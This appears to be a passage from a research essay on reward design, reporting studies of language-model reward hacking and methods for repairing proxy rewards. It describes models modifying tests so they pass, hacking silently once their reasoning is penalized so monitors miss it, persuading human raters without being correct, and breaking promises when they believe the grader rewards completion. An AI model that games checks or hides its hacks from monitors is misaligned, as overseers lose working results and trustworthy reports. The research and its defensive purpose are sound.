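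Xu presents these results as support for the theorem that optimal policies can jump when actions are tied. The support is limited because the comparison has only one model per setting. Xu also notes that random sampling and noisy updates make training runs drift apart. Repeating the first run with a different random seed would show how much of the difference came from the reward.

A deliberate edit provides clearer evidence that breaking ties works. If a reward counts only correct answers, a correct answer of 500 tokens ties with one of 5,000. Xu describes an experiment by Aggarwal and Welleck that broke this tie with the reward

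$$\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - 0.0003 \cdot |\text{requested length} - \text{actual length}|.$$

An answer that misses the requested length by 500 tokens loses only 0.15. The trained models learned to follow the requested length, and they solved more problems than a baseline that cut off the reasoning at a fixed limit. The coefficient is also small enough that correctness outweighs length in most cases. A correct answer scores higher than a wrong one of exactly the requested length unless it misses that length by more than 3,333 tokens.

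### What if the designer overlooks an action?

The dynamics are simple when a model only writes text, because each new token is added to the end of the text so far. An agent that runs code can also change files on a computer, and its designers may not anticipate all the ways it could use them.

Xu recounts OpenAI experiments that trained o3-mini models on programming tasks. The grader checked only whether the tests passed, and the models learned to modify the tests. The rate of attempted cheating reached nearly 80%. A designer who had compared only different ways of writing the program would have missed this option, so the computed margin, though correct for the options compared, would not have applied to what the models did.

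The trained model didn't cheat when a stronger grader penalized tampering. The reward change worked once the designers knew about the tampering and could detect it.

### Penalizing what the grader can see

Detection is often the hard part. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

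These percentages have different bases, so counts are easier to compare. If hacks rose in line with the associated features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end. In that case, silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. By this estimate, the telltale vocabulary declined much faster than open hacking.

In a comparable run after Google stopped showing the grader the model's reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, since the task reward could have encouraged hacking even without the penalty.

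Penalizing an agent's reasoning about a hack can fail to stop the hack. For example, suppose the hack always earns the full task reward of 1, while an honest attempt sometimes fails and earns 0.8 on average.

| Behavior | Original reward | Penalty of 0.5 for mentioning a hack | Penalty of 0.5 for hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack and mention it | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hack silently | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Solve the task honestly | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

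Silent hacking and open hacking start with the same reward, so any penalty on mentioning the hack makes silent hacking the single best choice. No penalty on mentions, however large, can make honesty the best choice, because a silent hack never incurs it. A penalty of just over 0.2 on the hacking itself would be enough, but the grader would have to recognize the hack.

The ideal model with a KL penalty behaves somewhat better. Lowering the reward for open hacks makes silent hacks and honest solutions more likely by the same factor, so total hacking falls, whereas in Google's run it apparently rose. The KL formula compares two finished models, but Google measured one model at the start and end of a run in which it was still learning the task.

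OpenAI had seen a similar result when it deliberately penalized o3-mini's reasoning. In Xu's account of that experiment, by Baker and colleagues, a monitor read the model's reasoning, and the model lost reward whenever the monitor flagged an attempted hack. The penalized model passed the tests honestly more often than the unpenalized one, but it still sometimes cheated. The monitor almost never caught this cheating, although it had caught nearly all of the unpenalized model's. Xu interprets this as an abrupt shift between strategies and concedes that the size of the reward change is unknown. The size doesn't matter in the example above, because any penalty for mentioning the hack favors hacking silently.

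Human graders have the same limitation when they can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one. Xu cites a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human preferences raised people's ratings of a model's performance by 9.4 points, while its true performance fell by 1.8. Increasing the reward for answers that people approve of would strengthen the incentive to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct.

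### Can the same reward teach different behavior?

An exact optimizer plans for every state, but a network trains on only some situations and has to extrapolate to the rest. Two networks trained with the same reward can therefore behave differently in situations they weren't trained on.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, review evidence of this from reward hacking. They cite work from 2025, including a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which training on overt hacks made models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training. Inoculation prompting reduces this effect by presenting the hack as acceptable in the training prompt, so the model can earn the reward without going against its instructions. The reward for hacking stays the same, but the model learns something different from it. The protection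 is partial, and Højmark and colleagues also cite later work in which inoculated models still generalized badly.

In inverse optimization, changing the prompt counts as a reward edit of size zero. If the prompt is treated as part of the state, the two runs are different problems, and the ordinary prompts that users write are states outside the inoculated training data. The training reward doesn't determine what the model does in those states.

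Højmark and colleagues also changed behavior without changing the reward, by altering what a model believed about its grader. They used checkpoints, saved versions of a model, from a run of OpenAI's o3 that trained capabilities but included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of synthetic documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leadership that prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

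| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The documents may have made honesty more prominent in general, since both early copies broke the promise much less often than the same checkpoint had before it was given them. But that can't explain the difference between two copies with matched documents. The later checkpoints didn't simply become more suggestible, either. Across 14 coding evaluations, the influence of beliefs about the grader tended to rise during training, while the influence of beliefs about users and leadership changed little.

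Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. In a separate test, they compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to hack rewards. The original shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the hacking version by 86.

Reward-seeking is hard to remove with a reward edit. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and one trying to do what the developers intend can give identical answers in training. Any reward function that scores only the answers then gives both models the same reward. Changing the reward can change both models' answers, but it can't favor one model over the other until their answers differ.

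The training process may still favor one of them. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model in which reward-seeking competes with habits that earn high reward without reasoning about reward. A habit may work in only a few environments, while reasoning about the grader can earn reward in all of them. More varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely to dominate, even if it starts rare. The boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so each time the starting probability of reward-seeking drops tenfold, the variety needed for it to dominate grows by about the same factor.

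The o3 results are consistent with the toy model's prediction, but they come from a single training run and don't isolate the effect of variety. The size of a reward edit doesn't reflect that effect, because variety changes which of two equally rewarded strategies a model learns.

### Repairing a reward with feedback

In practice, a designer rarely knows the complete target policy, but can often recognize that one run of an agent went better than another. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use such judgments to correct a proxy reward, meaning a simplified reward that omits part of what the designer wants. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, adds a learned correction $g$ to the proxy and repeats four steps:

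1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect runs from this policy and from a reference policy, which can be mediocre.
3. Ask which run is better in each pair.
4. Refit the correction to all the answers so far.

This closely resembles the cutting-plane algorithm from inverse optimization. Training replaces the forward solver, and a person who prefers the reference run supplies the next constraint.

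The repair method measures the size of a correction in its own way. For a run $h$, let $g(h)$ be the discounted sum of all the corrections along it. Apart from a term that rewards agreement with the stated preferences, the method minimizes

$$\lambda_1 \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{proxy right}} \big[g(h_1)^2 + g(h_2)^2\big] \;+\; \lambda_2 \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{proxy wrong}} \big[g(h_{\text{better}})^2\big].$$

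The first average covers pairs that the proxy already ranked correctly, and the second covers the others. Squaring resembles the L2 norm, but one important difference is that the penalty applies to the total correction for each run. Corrections that cancel within a run, including most of the effect of reward shaping, add nothing to the penalty, and neither do corrections to situations outside the compared runs.

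Second, the formula treats the two runs of a misranked pair differently. Suppose the proxy gives a bad run a total reward of 10 and a better run 7. The smallest L2 change lowers the bad run's total by 1.5 and raises the better run's by 1.5. The repair method penalizes only changes to the better run, so it lowers the bad run's total by 3 or more and barely changes the better run's. Rakhsha and colleagues' restricted edit also left the target's own rewards unchanged, and it too could be larger than the unrestricted minimum.

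Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept the larger correction because raising the reward of the better run can keep the agent from exploring. In one of their tests, an agent has to water all the tomatoes in a grid. The proxy also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered. The reference policy waters only a few tomatoes, but that is better than standing at the sprinkler. With the ordinary preference loss, the repaired reward overvalued the cells that the reference policy visited, and the agent went there without exploring the rest of the grid.

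The other three tests used simulators of pandemic lockdowns, insulin treatment and highway traffic. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had used similar environments in 2022 to study sudden changes in behavior under misspecified rewards. In the traffic test, the proxy reward is average speed, and self-driving cars maximize it by blocking the on-ramp so that other cars can't join the highway.

| Task | Comparisons per round | What the proxy gets wrong |
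|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 361 | Counts tomatoes that only look watered |
| Traffic | 361 | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes |
| Insulin | 1,521 | Puts the cost of treatment before the patient's health |
| Pandemic | 6,241 | Omits the political cost of lockdowns |

After two rounds, the method achieved substantially higher true reward than every alternative in every task except traffic, where it matched a method that learns a reward from scratch. It also outperformed the reference policy in every task. Each result averages three random seeds, and the pairwise comparisons came from the true reward with simulated noise. A person would have had to judge more than 12,000 pairs of pandemic runs to reach the second update.

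Learning the reward from scratch was less stable. After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato grid, the method had learned to reward entering any cell with a tomato, so the agent stayed at one tomato and collected the reward repeatedly. Its performance rose and fell as more comparisons were added. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute such swings to small reward changes that cause large changes in performance. Exact optimizers behave the same way when two policies are nearly tied.

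The repair process can also stop too early. The cutting-plane algorithm ends when an exact solver proves that no rival is better than the target. Training can't provide this proof, since a better-scoring policy may exist that the agent hasn't found yet. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw this happen in the insulin task. The repaired reward worked at the original training length, but the agent's true performance eventually deteriorated when training continued. The traffic and pandemic rewards still worked under the same test.

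Under strong assumptions, including noiseless preferences, once the trained policy stops changing, it is provably at least as good as the reference policy, though it may not be the best possible policy. If the trained policy already outperforms the reference and the proxy reward ranks the two correctly, further comparisons between them give no reason to change the proxy, even if a third policy is better than both.

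A related method by Cao and colleagues also learns a correction to a proxy, but it selects pairs of runs to compare from the current policy, choosing those where the prediction is most uncertain. It had worked well in robotics tasks, but in the tomato grid the agent kept heading for the sprinkler. The comparisons could reveal only which of its routes to the sprinkler passed more tomatoes, so the corrections never sent it to the rest of the grid. Finding a good correction depends on which rival behaviors the designer sees and on how the method measures the correction's size.

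### Is an idealized edit still useful?

The smallest edit is a lower bound on the reward change needed to make a target behavior optimal, but not on what it takes to change a trained model's behavior. Højmark and colleagues shifted promise-breaking by 78 percentage points without any reward edit, and early stopping can leave a model with a behavior that its reward doesn't favor. A developer who relies on the bound for security is therefore protected at most against someone who can change only the reward, and then only if training comes close to the optimum.

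The calculation can also rank possible replacement behaviors by how large an edit each one needs. The hacking example supports this use, because silent hacking needs almost no edit to replace open hacking, and models trained with that kind of penalty did hack silently more often. But the designer has to think of the silent version first. Starting probabilities can also make the ranking wrong. A behavior with a slightly higher reward that appears in 0.1% of answers may end up less common than one that appears in 10%, because training ends before the first one spreads.

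A small gap is the most dependable of the three results, and it serves as a warning that the reward barely distinguishes two behaviors, so noise, the starting model or a minor edit may determine which one the agent learns. Developers can use this deliberately, as the length penalty shows. A large gap is much less dependable as reassurance, because it covers only the actions on the designer's list and the situations in which the reward applies. The most useful comparison may be between a violation the grader can detect and the same violation hidden from it. If the gap between them is close to zero, the designer needs a better way to detect the violation, and a larger penalty won't help.
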